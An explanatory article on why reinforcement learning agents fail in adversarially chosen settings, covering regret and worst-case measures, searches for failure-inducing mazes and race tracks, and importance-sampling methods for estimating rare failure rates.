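# Why reinforcement learning agents fail in adversarially chosen environments

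## What an adversarial environment setting is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Programs trained this way have beaten a world champion at Go and played the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II at a professional level or above (Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

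An adversarial environment setting is a set of circumstances, such as a maze, a starting position or a level of friction, that somebody has picked out because a given agent does badly in it, usually with an automated search. Researchers usually measure an agent's ability by its average performance over many episodes, which can be excellent even if the agent fails almost every time in a few particular settings. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues showed in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* that agents that navigate mazes as well as people do on average can still fail to find the goal in some very simple mazes.

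### An agent in a maze

Suppose an agent has to find a goal in a maze, which is a grid of open and walled cells. At each step the agent moves left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments, uses rules like these, with 50 points for entering the goal cell, −1 for every step and a limit of 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 12 steps scores 38 points, and one that wanders until time runs out scores −100.

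The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In most current work, the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The agent may observe much less than the whole maze. For example, the maze agent in *AMAGO* (2023), a paper on adaptive agents, receives the distance to the nearest wall in each of four directions and, by default, its own coordinates.

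The return is the total reward from one episode. Many researchers discount later rewards, which means multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t* for some number γ a little below 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal is worth about 0.61 at step 50 and 0.13 at step 200, so discounting favours short routes.

The rules so far don't specify the positions of the walls, the start or the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues call these "free parameters" in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). An environment setting is one choice of values for all the free parameters. Some papers call it a "level" instead.

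Researchers usually create settings with a procedural generator, a program that turns random numbers into settings according to fixed rules, rather than choosing them by hand. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Procgen, a suite of games in which a single number, the seed, determines each level. The standard protocol for Procgen is to train an agent on 200 levels and then test it on the generator's full range. A procedural generator defines a probability distribution over settings, so some mazes come up often, some hardly ever, and some never.

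### Average, worst case and regret

V(π, θ) is the expected return of a policy π in a setting θ, meaning its average return over many episodes in the same maze. Returns can vary between episodes because both the policy and the environment may involve chance.

Average-case performance is the expectation of V over a stated distribution D of settings:

average(π) = E[V(π, θ)], with θ ~ D

Worst-case performance is the lowest value of V in a stated set S of settings:

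worst(π) = min V(π, θ), over all θ in S

Regret belongs to a single setting. It is the gap between the best expected return that any policy could get there and the expected return of the policy in question:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), the maximum running over all policies π′

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 mazes, all equally likely, and the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for not reaching it, without discounting. V is then the success rate. An agent that always solves 990 of the mazes and never solves the other 10 has an average-case performance of 99% and a worst-case performance of zero. An agent that reaches the goal 99% of the time in every maze has the same average, but its worst-case performance is also 99%.

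Now add an eleventh unsolved maze, one in which walls seal off the goal completely. The average slips to 990/1,001, about 98.9%, and the worst case stays at zero. But zero is now the worst case of every possible agent, a perfect one included, so the figure no longer says anything about this agent in particular. Regret does better:

| Mazes | Agent's success rate | Best possible success rate | Regret |
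|---|---|---|---|
| 990 that the agent solves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 that it never solves, with a route | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 that it never solves, with no route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The random maze generator in *AMAGO* can produce layouts that no agent could complete within the time limit. An adversary makes impossible mazes more likely. When Dennis and colleagues rewarded a maze-building program only for lowering an agent's return, it built mazes with unreachable goals.

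The choice between these measures is an old problem in decision theory. Dennis and colleagues link averaging over all settings with equal weight to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, maximising the worst-case result to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, and minimising the greatest regret to a rule by Leonard Savage.

One difficulty with regret is that calculating it requires knowing the best achievable return. A shortest-path calculation gives this for a small maze, but for most tasks nobody knows it, and Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls exact calculation generally intractable. Researchers therefore use estimates. For example, Dennis and colleagues train a second agent in the same settings and subtract the first agent's average return from the second agent's best return.

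The definition of regret is also a little unfair to an agent that has to explore, because the maximum runs over all policies, including one with the route through that particular maze built in. Under the scoring of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, if the shortest route takes 10 steps and the agent explores sensibly and arrives in 30, its regret is 40 − 20 = 20, even though an agent new to the maze could not have known the shortest route. A pass-or-fail reward with a generous time limit mostly avoids this problem.

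Worst-case performance depends heavily on S. Enlarging S can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a worst-case figure means very little unless S is stated. S is usually far too large to check every setting, so a search returns only the worst setting it found. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time there, the true worst case is 20% or lower. A search that finds no bad setting gives no comparable guarantee, because a better search might have found one. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) warns that testing against a weak adversary creates a false sense of security.

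### What an adversary can change

An adversary is a person, program or learned model that chooses the setting or the opponent to make the agent fail. The most literal way to change the setting is to change its layout. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) describes a contest on a grid in which the agent tries to get from the north-west corner to the south-east corner in as few steps as possible, while the environment arranges the walls to make it take as many as possible. Moving the starting cell or the goal also changes the layout, as does choosing where the players stand at the start of a football match.

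An environment's physics can change while its layout stays the same. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty robotics and control tasks, varies gravity, wind, friction and the robot's body, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5 in the simulator's units. An adversary may set such values once, before the episode starts, or push the agent at every step. Fixing a few parameters per episode often gives more plausible physics, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and also better fits the word "setting".

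An environment can also include an opponent. For example, one task in *Robust Gymnasium* adds a second robot arm that gets in the way of the first. Kirk and colleagues point out that other players can be treated mathematically as part of the environment's dynamics. The formulas above therefore still apply if θ includes the opponent's policy. Research on opponents has nonetheless developed its own methods. Unlike a fixed wall, an opponent can respond to the agent during the episode.

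An adversary can also falsify what the agent observes without changing the maze, the physics or the opponent. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification on the difference between altering observations and altering dynamics. A false observation doesn't change the true state of the world, so it does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics change what happens next even if the agent's decision stays the same. Wu and colleagues also list the agent's actions and rewards as targets. Schott and colleagues instead treat tampering with actions, such as turning "left" into "right", as a change to the dynamics, and they leave out rewards because a trained agent no longer uses them.

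The first attacks on trained deep reinforcement learning agents altered what the agents observed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues modified the screen images that reached agents playing four Atari games. They often cut the agents' scores by half or more with changes so small that converting the images to ordinary 8-bit format would erase them. This kind of attacker must be able to change the agent's input directly, and needs either the network's weights or access to the training environment to train a substitute. A maze whose layout makes the agent fail requires none of this, because the agent observes the maze as it really is.

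Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing the same weakness before Huang and colleagues did. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) still found it in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot by standard methods, and its average return fell from 5,381 without interference to −3,107 under the most damaging of six attacks on its observations. How much this matters outside a simulator depends on who could carry out the attack. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of hostile opponents, starts from the objection that people and other agents in the real world can usually influence what an agent sees only by acting in front of it.

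Finding a maze where the agent fails may also require some access to the agent, since a search may have to run it in thousands of candidate mazes. But only the search requires that access. Once such a maze exists, whether by design or by accident, the agent fails in it without anyone tampering with the agent.

### Malice, testing and bad luck

An adversary is sometimes a real enemy, such as a rival who has worked out where to park a pallet so that a warehouse robot gets stuck. In most of the research, the adversary is a tester who wants to find failures before users do. Kohli and colleagues compare this to red-teaming, in which a team attacks its own side's software, and extend the idea to failures that arise naturally. An adversary can also represent bad luck. Real friction may differ from the simulator's, or a delivery may block the usual corridor, and a designer who does not know how likely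 such events are may prefer to ask how bad they could get.

If 500 mazes arrive at random each day, the 99% agent fails about five times a day, and its average success rate is the number its owner needs. If an enemy picks the mazes and knows one of the ten bad ones, the agent fails every time, and the average doesn't predict its performance.

What a failure shows also depends on whether the chosen setting could have come from the training distribution. If the agent trained on mazes from the same generator, the ten it can't solve could have come from that distribution. The 99% figure already accounts for them, and the agent may have met them many times in training, so an unfamiliar kind of maze doesn't explain the failures. If a tester instead builds a maze with corridors twice as long as any the generator makes, a failure there shows how far the agent's skill extends beyond its training,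 which the 99% figure doesn't measure.

When a setting consists of numbers, it is easy to tell whether each one falls inside the training range. If an agent trained under gravity between 8 and 12 metres per second squared, researchers call testing it at 10 interpolation and testing it at 15 extrapolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a setting with several parameters can mix the two, for instance with gravity inside the training range and friction outside it.

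Layouts are harder to classify as inside or outside the training distribution. Dennis and colleagues tested their agents in mazes with a number of blocks that never occurred in training, so those mazes were outside it. They also used a simple four-room layout with a number of blocks within the training range. That layout is strictly inside the distribution, but random placement would hardly ever produce it, so an agent could train for a very long time without seeing it. If each cell of a 10-by-10 grid is wall or open with equal chance, for example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible grids, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, all inside the distribution. An agent that trains on a billion of them has seen fewer than one in 10²¹, and an adversary can search the rest.

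## Mazes and race tracks built to make agents fail

The simplest way to find a maze that defeats an agent is to test the agent in randomly generated mazes, but this works badly if such mazes are rare. Suppose one in every 100,000 generated mazes makes the agent fail nearly every time. A tester who tries 1,000 mazes then has about a 1% chance of finding one. In 2018, Ruderman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind instead used a search guided by the agent's results.

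Ruderman presented the study the following year at a workshop on safe machine learning. According to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019), 14 of the workshop's 35 accepted papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model fail, typically images with small alterations. Another speaker, Ian Goodfellow, urged researchers to look beyond small alterations, as the maze study did by changing the structure of the agent's surroundings.

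### A search that changes the maze

The agents in the study moved through procedurally generated three-dimensional mazes. They had a first-person view, so they could see only what was in front of them. An agent with this view has to explore, and it helps to remember where it has already been. It can fail in ways that an agent with a map would not, such as repeatedly walking up the same dead end.

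Reinforcement learning agents had recently reached human-level performance on this task, measured as an average over generated mazes. That result doesn't show how agents compare with people in the particular mazes that the search later found.

Kohli and colleagues describe the search as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. A derivative measures how much a result changes when an input changes very slightly. Neural networks learn by using derivatives, but a maze has no obvious ones, because each cell either contains a wall or doesn't. A derivative-free search only has to propose a maze, run the agent there and record how much reward the agent collects.

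A simple search of this kind could start from a maze in which the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The tester makes ten copies, moves one wall in each, discards any copy in which the goal is unreachable, and runs the agent 100 times in each remaining copy. If the agent succeeds only 88% of the time in one copy, the tester starts the next round from that copy. Twenty rounds take at most 20,000 episodes. Unlike random testing, which starts over with every maze, this search builds on each small drop in the success rate.

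Chance can mislead such a search. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 90% in all ten copies, and the tester runs it only ten times in each. The agent then has about a 50% chance of succeeding seven times or fewer in at least one copy. A search that always picks the lowest score will therefore tend to pick mazes where the agent was unlucky, along with mazes where it really does fail more often. Running more episodes per maze reduces this problem, and the tester can check whether the failure is real by running new episodes in the final maze.

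The search also needs partial failures to guide it. If the agent succeeds every time in all ten copies, the tester has no basis for choosing between them. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) had this problem with agents that failed extremely rarely, so they trained a neural network to predict where failures were likely.

### Failure in simple mazes

The search found mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal at all. Kohli and colleagues illustrate this with a chart of the probability that an agent fails in an episode, for many different mazes. The probability is low for most mazes but close to 1 for a small fraction. When the researchers sampled mazes at random, they almost never saw ones with a high probability of failure.

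Ruderman and colleagues could remove many of the walls from the mazes their search found, and the failure probability stayed high. They described some of the resulting mazes as "surprisingly simple". This is more interesting than the original failures alone, because a search that minimises reward may well arrive at long, winding mazes full of dead ends, where a person might also run out of time.

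Removing a wall never lengthens the shortest path to the goal, so the best achievable return can't fall. If the agent keeps failing as walls disappear, its regret stays the same or grows, and the difficulty of the original maze can't be the whole explanation. Removing walls might still make the maze harder for a particular agent, perhaps because it uses them as landmarks, but that would be a weakness in how the agent navigates.

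Simplifying a maze also helps diagnose why an agent fails. Programmers often shorten an input that crashes their software until they have the smallest version that still crashes it, because this leaves fewer possible causes. If an agent fails in a maze with 60 walls, any of them might be involved, but if it still fails with only five, a researcher can move those one at a time and see what changes.

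### Could the training generator have made these mazes?

DeepMind's account doesn't make clear whether the mazes came from within the training distribution. The remark that random sampling "almost never" found mazes with high failure probabilities suggests that it occasionally did, in which case some of those mazes were within it. But Kohli and colleagues don't state that they limited the search to mazes the generator could make, and removing walls may have produced mazes emptier than any the agents had trained on. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly restricted their adversaries to the training distribution.

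If the mazes the agents failed were inside the distribution, they barely affected the agents' average success rate. One maze in 100,000 that an agent always fails lowers its average by a thousandth of a percentage point, and someone who used the agent only in mazes from the same generator might reasonably accept that.

If the mazes where the agents failed were outside the training distribution, the failures are evidence that the agents had learned something narrower than how to find a goal in a maze. A person who can solve a complicated maze can usually solve the same maze with half its walls removed.

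The distinction matters less if the mazes were like Dennis and colleagues' four-room layout, which the generator could produce but hardly ever would. Ruderman and colleagues seem to have considered something similar, since they ask whether the distribution of settings contains "important biases".

The main claim, that an agent with human-level average performance can fail completely in a simple maze, holds in all these cases. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that such an agent fails in simple mazes of the kind it trained on.

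### Mazes that defeat more than one agent

Mazes that made one agent fail also made other agents fail, including some whose neural networks had a significantly different structure. This makes it unlikely that the search was only exploiting an accident in one network's weights, because a maze that depended on such an accident would probably have been harmless to an agent with different weights.

The cause is more likely something the agents shared, such as the task, the training mazes or the learning method. Transfer between architectures doesn't show which of these is responsible. A researcher could test the role of the training mazes by training the same architecture on different mazes and checking whether the failures persist.

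A maze that is hard for one agent may not be hard for another. *Learning to Design Games* trained a maze builder on an 8-by-8 grid against four kinds of agent: one that took the best route, one that explored each branch to its end before turning back, one that followed a right-hand rule, and a neural network that was still learning. The mazes developed differently depending on the agent. This suggests that agents with different habits have different weaknesses, though it doesn't prove that a maze built for one would have been easy for the others. If different habits do lead to different weaknesses, the DeepMind agents may have failed in the same mazes because they had learned similar habits despite their different architectures.

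Transfer helps an attacker who can't run the target agent thousands of times, because they can search for a maze using a substitute agent and hope it works on the target too. Transfer also makes a second agent less useful as a backup. Two agents that each fail in 1% of mazes will both fail in only 0.01% of mazes if their failures are independent, but in 1% if they fail in exactly the same mazes.

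### Searching for bad race tracks

In *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019) searched for settings where agents perform badly in two other environments, a single-agent racing game and a game in which four agents gather resources. They changed only the spatial layout in each game.

A race track is harder to alter piece by piece than a maze, because changing a few pixels usually breaks the track. Everett and colleagues therefore used a neural network called a variational autoencoder. According to the longer manuscript of *Optimising Worlds*, they started with 10,000 tracks from an existing procedural generator, each stored as a 64-by-64-pixel image. One half of the network, the encoder, learned to compress each image into ten numbers, and the other half, the decoder, learned to turn ten numbers back into a track.

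After training, the researchers could choose any ten numbers and the decoder would draw the corresponding track. The space of possible choices is called the latent space. Searching it means adjusting ten numbers instead of 4,096 pixels, and nearby points usually give similar tracks, so a search can improve a promising track in small steps.

The main search method was CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. In each round it proposed 21 sets of ten numbers, and the agent drove each resulting track eight times, for 168 episodes. The method then moved its next proposals towards the tracks with the lowest average reward and adjusted how widely to spread them. For comparison, the researchers tried Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to decide what to test next. CMA-ES found more of the very bad tracks, but Bayesian optimisation needed only a fifth as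 many samples, which makes it a good option when each test takes a lot of time or resources.

The racing agent observed its surroundings, position and velocity. It earned reward in proportion to its speed along the track, lost 0.2 at each step, and lost 300 if it left the track, which also ended the episode. It trained for 10,000 episodes. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 random tracks before searching for the tracks where it performed worst and best. They did the same for the resource game. They rescaled all rewards to between 0 and 1.

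| Environment | Average over 1,000 random layouts | Worst layout found | Best layout found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| Resource gathering | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The agent consistently crashed on the worst race track, which had many sharp, unexpected corners, but never crashed on the best one, which was close to a plain rectangle.

The race track on which the agent did worst was clearly one the procedural generator could have made, whereas this is unclear for the DeepMind mazes. The decoder did not always draw valid tracks, so the researchers replaced each drawing with the most similar track from the generator. The agent therefore did poorly on the kind of track it had trained on.

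But the racing agent also failed much more often. It crashed in 11% of its episodes on random tracks, so ordinary testing would have revealed the problem very quickly. The search added information about where the crashes happen. The 11% figure alone doesn't show whether the agent crashes occasionally on every track or almost every time on certain tracks. Everett and colleagues found many tracks on which it crashed more than half the time, and these typically had at least one sharp corner.

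### Low reward and bad decisions

In the resource game, each of four agents receives 1 point for every resource it collects. Resources grow back, and they grow back faster when other resources are nearby. The group therefore collects more in the long run if the agents leave some resources untouched, but each agent has an incentive to take what it can before the others do. The goal of the search was to minimise the total reward of all four agents.

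The search made the agents fail by spreading the resources out. Every layout had the same number of resources, but in the worst one they were too far apart to help each other grow back. The group's reward fell from an average of 0.61 to 0.05. In the best layout, the search had removed walls and grouped the resources together.

This fall of more than 90% is larger than the racing agent's, but it is much weaker evidence of bad decisions. When resources grow back slowly, there is less to collect, so part of the fall would have happened even with perfect agents.

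Everett and colleagues report the group's reward but not the best reward that any agents could have collected in that layout, so we can't tell how well the group did. If the best possible reward was 0.07, the group's regret was only 0.02, and the agents did nearly as well as possible in a layout that offered very little. If it was 0.40, their regret was 0.35, and they missed most of the available reward.

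A researcher could narrow down the explanation by training a new group of agents in the worst layout alone. If the new group collected far more than 0.05, the original agents' decisions would be at least part of the cause. If it also collected about 0.05, the comparison would be less informative, because the new group might have trained badly.

With several agents, it also matters whose regret the researcher measures. Four agents that cooperate perfectly might leave enough resources for the supply to grow back, while a single agent that holds back among three greedy ones may go hungry. The group can therefore have a large regret even if no member could have done better by changing only its own behaviour.

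The racing result is easier to interpret, although sharp corners slightly lower the best achievable reward because any driver has to slow down for them. An agent that uses all 300 steps loses at most 60 points in time penalties, whereas an agent that crashes loses 300 points and ends the episode. If the track can be driven slowly without crashing, consistently crashing on it is a serious mistake. The simplified mazes are even better evidence, because removing walls can't have made the goal harder to reach for an agent that knows the way.

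A search that minimises reward can end in a barren world for the same reason that Dennis and colleagues' maze builder made goals unreachable. A tester looking for bad decisions has to search instead for high regret, or for an event, such as a crash, that a competent agent could have avoided.

### Retraining on selected tracks and worlds

Everett and colleagues also used their search to choose training tracks. They collected tracks on which the racing agent crashed more than half the time, trained new agents on those tracks alone, and tested them on random tracks. The crash rate fell from 11% to 4%, but the average reward also fell by 5% because the new agents drove more slowly.

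This improvement suggests that many of the original crashes were avoidable. The original agent crashed nearly three times as often as the new ones, losing 300 points each time, but still earned more reward on average. Its crashes may therefore result partly from what the researchers rewarded, as well as from what the agent failed to learn. Driving fast increased the reward on most tracks, and an agent that can see only its immediate surroundings may have to choose its speed before a sharp corner comes into view.

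These figures are averages over random tracks. Everett and colleagues don't report a new search against the retrained agents, so those agents may do just as badly on other tracks. The researchers list further rounds of searching and retraining as future work.

In the resource game, the researchers selected training worlds for a different purpose. They gave one of the four agents a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. An agent with the beam would typically fire it as often as possible and keep the resources for itself. The researchers then picked worlds in which nobody was hit during an entire episode. In most of these, walls separated the armed agent from the others.

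The researchers trained new agents only in these peaceful worlds and tested them in random ones. A measure of conflict, based on how long agents spent out of the game, fell from 0.51 to 0.05. A measure of how equally the four agents shared the rewards rose from 0.33 to 0.78, although the group collected less in total.

The racing agents had improved by practising where the original agent failed, but the armed agent changed because its training kept it away from the situations that caused the trouble. According to Everett and colleagues, it never learned to associate the beam with higher reward. This improvement is more fragile, since an agent that continued to learn in ordinary worlds might well make that association.

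## Estimating how often a trained agent fails

A search that finds a maze or race track where an agent fails shows that the agent can fail, but not how often it will. Anyone deciding whether to use a robot needs to know both. Two walking robots may each have a starting position that makes them fall, but if one falls once in a hundred episodes and the other once in a million, only the second may be worth using.

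The obvious way to measure a failure probability is to run the agent in random settings from the distribution it will face and count the failures. This works well when failures are common, but when they are rare it can take more episodes than training did.

### How many episodes random testing takes

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance that N independent episodes contain no failure at all is

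(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

If an agent fails with small probability p in each episode, a tester who runs 1/p episodes expects to see one failure but has about a 37% chance of seeing none. That chance falls to about 14% after 2/p episodes and 5% after 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a small number ε therefore takes about 3/ε episodes, assuming the agent never fails during the test.

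*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, applies this rule to the small tests common with real robots. Twenty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 13.9%, and fifty show that it is below 5.8%. The survey adds that even these limits may be too optimistic, because robot trials often share a setup or an operator and so may not be independent.

Each failure during the test increases the number of episodes needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying reinforcement learning agents, calculates how many episodes it takes to show with 90% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time. It takes 45 episodes if the agent never fails, 77 if it fails once and 132 if it fails three times. Much lower failure rates take far more runs to show. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a rate below one in a billion takes roughly three billion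 runs without a failure.

Uesato and colleagues trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing, and the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes of that agent, more than it was trained on, would expect 2.7 falls but would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing none. Few people test an agent for longer than they trained it, and with 10,000 episodes the chance of seeing no falls is 91%.

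Measuring an average return is usually much easier. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees with probability 1 − δ that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by less than t after

n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

episodes, where losses range from 0 to a. If a is 1, and both t and δ are 0.05, about 600 episodes are enough. But if a crash counts as a loss of 1,000, the same guarantee takes a million times as many. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that thinks one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to find out whether its car was worth selling.

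### Two agents that seldom fail

The humanoid is modelled in the MuJoCo physics simulator and has 21 degrees of freedom. It earns more reward the higher it holds its head, and it fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The environment setting is its starting pose.

The researchers took these poses from recordings of another trained agent, leaving out every recording that ended in a fall. That agent stayed on its feet after each pose, so a fall from one of them is very probably a mistake that a better policy would have avoided.

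The second task was driving in TORCS, a car racing simulator. The setting was the shape of the track, and a failure was any collision with a wall. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, far less often than Everett and colleagues' racing agent.

All the agents were tested in familiar kinds of settings. The humanoid's test poses came from the same distribution as its training poses, so an unfamiliar kind of start can't explain its falls. The collection held about 60 million poses and the agent trained for only about 275,000 episodes, so it had probably never started from the exact pose from which it fell, but it had started from many similar ones.

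The researchers trained the driving agents on tracks with sharper corners, because this reduced their failure rate roughly 20-fold, and then tested them on the original, gentler tracks. The remaining crashes therefore happened on tracks that should have been easy compared with those in training.

### Learning where failures are likely

Let f\*(x) be the agent's true failure probability in a setting x. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network, the failure predictor f(x), to estimate this probability. Calculating f(x) takes far less time than running an episode, so a tester can screen thousands of settings and run the agent only in those where f(x) is high.

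The predictor has to learn from examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. Each episode is also scored only as a pass or a fail, so one in which the humanoid nearly topples counts the same as one in which it stands still. A search like the one for mazes would therefore have almost nothing to guide it.

The researchers' solution was to use data from weaker agents, namely earlier versions of the same agent. These had failed much more often, and the episodes already existed because they were part of training. The method has three steps:

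1. During training, record the setting of each episode, how far training has progressed, how much random noise the policy contains for the sake of exploration, and whether the agent fails.
2. Discard the beginning of training, when the agent fails very frequently. This left the last 150,000 episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
3. Train the predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the setting, the stage of training and the amount of noise. To test the finished agent, enter the values that describe it.

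A simplified case shows why this might work. Suppose the failure probability is the setting's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. Then an early agent that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many examples for learning which settings are difficult.

The predictor's estimates of how often the final agent fails may still be far off, but the error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, and the rest of the method needs only the ratios between predictions. For example, if two poses have true failure probabilities of 0.002% and 0.001%, and the predictor gives 2% and 1%, it still correctly rates the first pose as twice as likely to cause a failure.

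### Finding a first failure

Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of random settings from the test distribution, ran the agent once in the setting that the learned predictor scored highest, and drew a new batch if the agent succeeded. Each batch contained 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses. They drew new batches because the predictor's highest score may be a mistake, which makes it risky to keep testing a single setting. A tester who knew f\* exactly would see a failure fastest by running the agent repeatedly in the setting where f\* is highest.

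| Task | Episodes to a first failure, guided search | Episodes to a first failure, random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3 to 11) | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19 to 56) | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) |

The figures are medians over five agents, with the range in brackets. Kohli and colleagues say that the method detects in minutes failures that would otherwise have taken days to find. For the humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average. The guided search takes 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it is still about 60 times faster overall.

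A first failure after 33 episodes means that the humanoid fell in about 3% of the episodes that the search selected. That is thousands of times its usual rate, but far below the rate in the worst mazes of the DeepMind study, where agents failed almost every time. As with the racing agent's crashes, this is an average, and a few of the poses could cause a fall nearly every time.

Larger batches made the search more selective and faster. With 100,000 poses per batch, the median for the humanoid fell from 33 episodes to 11, and with 1,000 poses it rose to 173.

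The researchers also tried the simpler method of rerunning the settings in which the agent had failed during training, starting with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned to cope with the poses that once made it fall but still fell from others.

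### From selected settings to a failure rate

The humanoid's 3% figure is not its failure probability, because the tester picked the poses. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for correcting this. The tester chooses risky settings more often than they would normally occur, then weights each failure by the setting's normal probability divided by the probability that the tester would choose it.

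Suppose that settings occur with density D(x) in normal use and that the tester draws them with density q(x) instead. Each failure then counts as D(x)/q(x) failures, and the estimate is the weighted number of failures divided by the number of episodes. Its expected value is

Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · f\*(x) = Σ D(x) · f\*(x) = p

The q(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased (correct on average) for any q that gives a nonzero probability to every setting in which the agent can fail. A poor failure predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

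Uesato and colleagues chose q(x) in proportion to √f(x) · D(x). Suppose a humanoid has only two starting poses. It starts upright in 90% of episodes and falls in 1 of every 10,000 of those episodes. It starts crouched in the other 10% and falls in 81 of every 10,000 of those. Its overall failure probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0081 = 0.0009.

| | Upright | Crouched |
|---|---|---|
| Share of normal episodes, D | 0.9 | 0.1 |
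| Failure probability, f | 0.0001 | 0.0081 |
| √f × D | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Share of test episodes, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each fall, D/q | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected falls in 100,000 test episodes | 5 | 405 |
| Expected falls after weighting | 9 | 81 |

The weighted falls add up to 90 in 100,000, which is the correct rate of 0.0009. Without the weights, the tester would count 410 falls and estimate a rate more than four times too high.

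In this example, using the square root makes the estimate's variance, the usual measure of its spread, 64% lower than with random testing. Testing each pose in direct proportion to its risk would leave the variance the same as with random testing. It would put 90% of the tests in the crouched pose, and the 10,000 upright tests would produce only one fall on average. Each upright fall would have a weight of 9, so the estimate would rise or fall depending on how many happened to occur. In general, the part of the variance that depends on q is Σ D(x)² f\*(x)/q(x), and making q proportional to √f\*(x) · D(x) minimizes it.

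In practice, the tester draws a random setting from D and keeps it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, the tester discards it without running the agent. The settings that remain have the right density. The tester can replace the square root with another power of f. A higher power may work better if the predictor overestimates risk, and a lower one may work better if it underestimates risk.

### How well the estimates worked

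An estimate counted as good if it was within a factor of three of the true failure probability. Methods were compared by how many episodes they needed to produce a good estimate 95% of the time. The true probabilities were measured separately, using 5 million random episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

| Task | Guided estimate | Random testing | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 episodes | 11,000 episodes | 14-fold |
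| Humanoid | 15,000 episodes | 510,000 episodes | 34-fold |

The figure of 510,000 episodes is about what we would expect for failures this rare. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, a test of that length contains 4.6 falls on average. There is about a 5% chance that it contains fewer than two, which would make the estimated failure rate more than three times too low.

The savings are much smaller than for finding a first failure. A search can succeed by finding only one kind of failure, but an estimate of the total risk has to cover every kind that contributes much to it. A factor of three is also a generous margin, allowing anything from one fall in 37,000 episodes to one in 330,000.

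Even a rough estimate can help in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from evenly spaced points in its training. With random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed during the evaluation, so there was no basis for choosing among them. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select.

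Most of the 36 versions without a failure could still fail. When the researchers ran each of the 50 versions for 160,000 episodes, which took 231 days of processor time, only two never fell. Reliability also did not improve steadily during training, so taking the latest version would have been a poor choice. An agent's average return usually rises more or less steadily, so a developer watching only the return would not notice that falls had become more frequent.

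### When weaker agents fail differently

The method depends on weaker agents failing in ways related to how the final agent fails. This is plausible for versions of the same agent a few hours apart, but it could be false. An agent might learn to recover from a crouch but pick up a habit that makes it fall from some upright poses. A tester using the predictor would then focus on crouched poses that are no longer dangerous.

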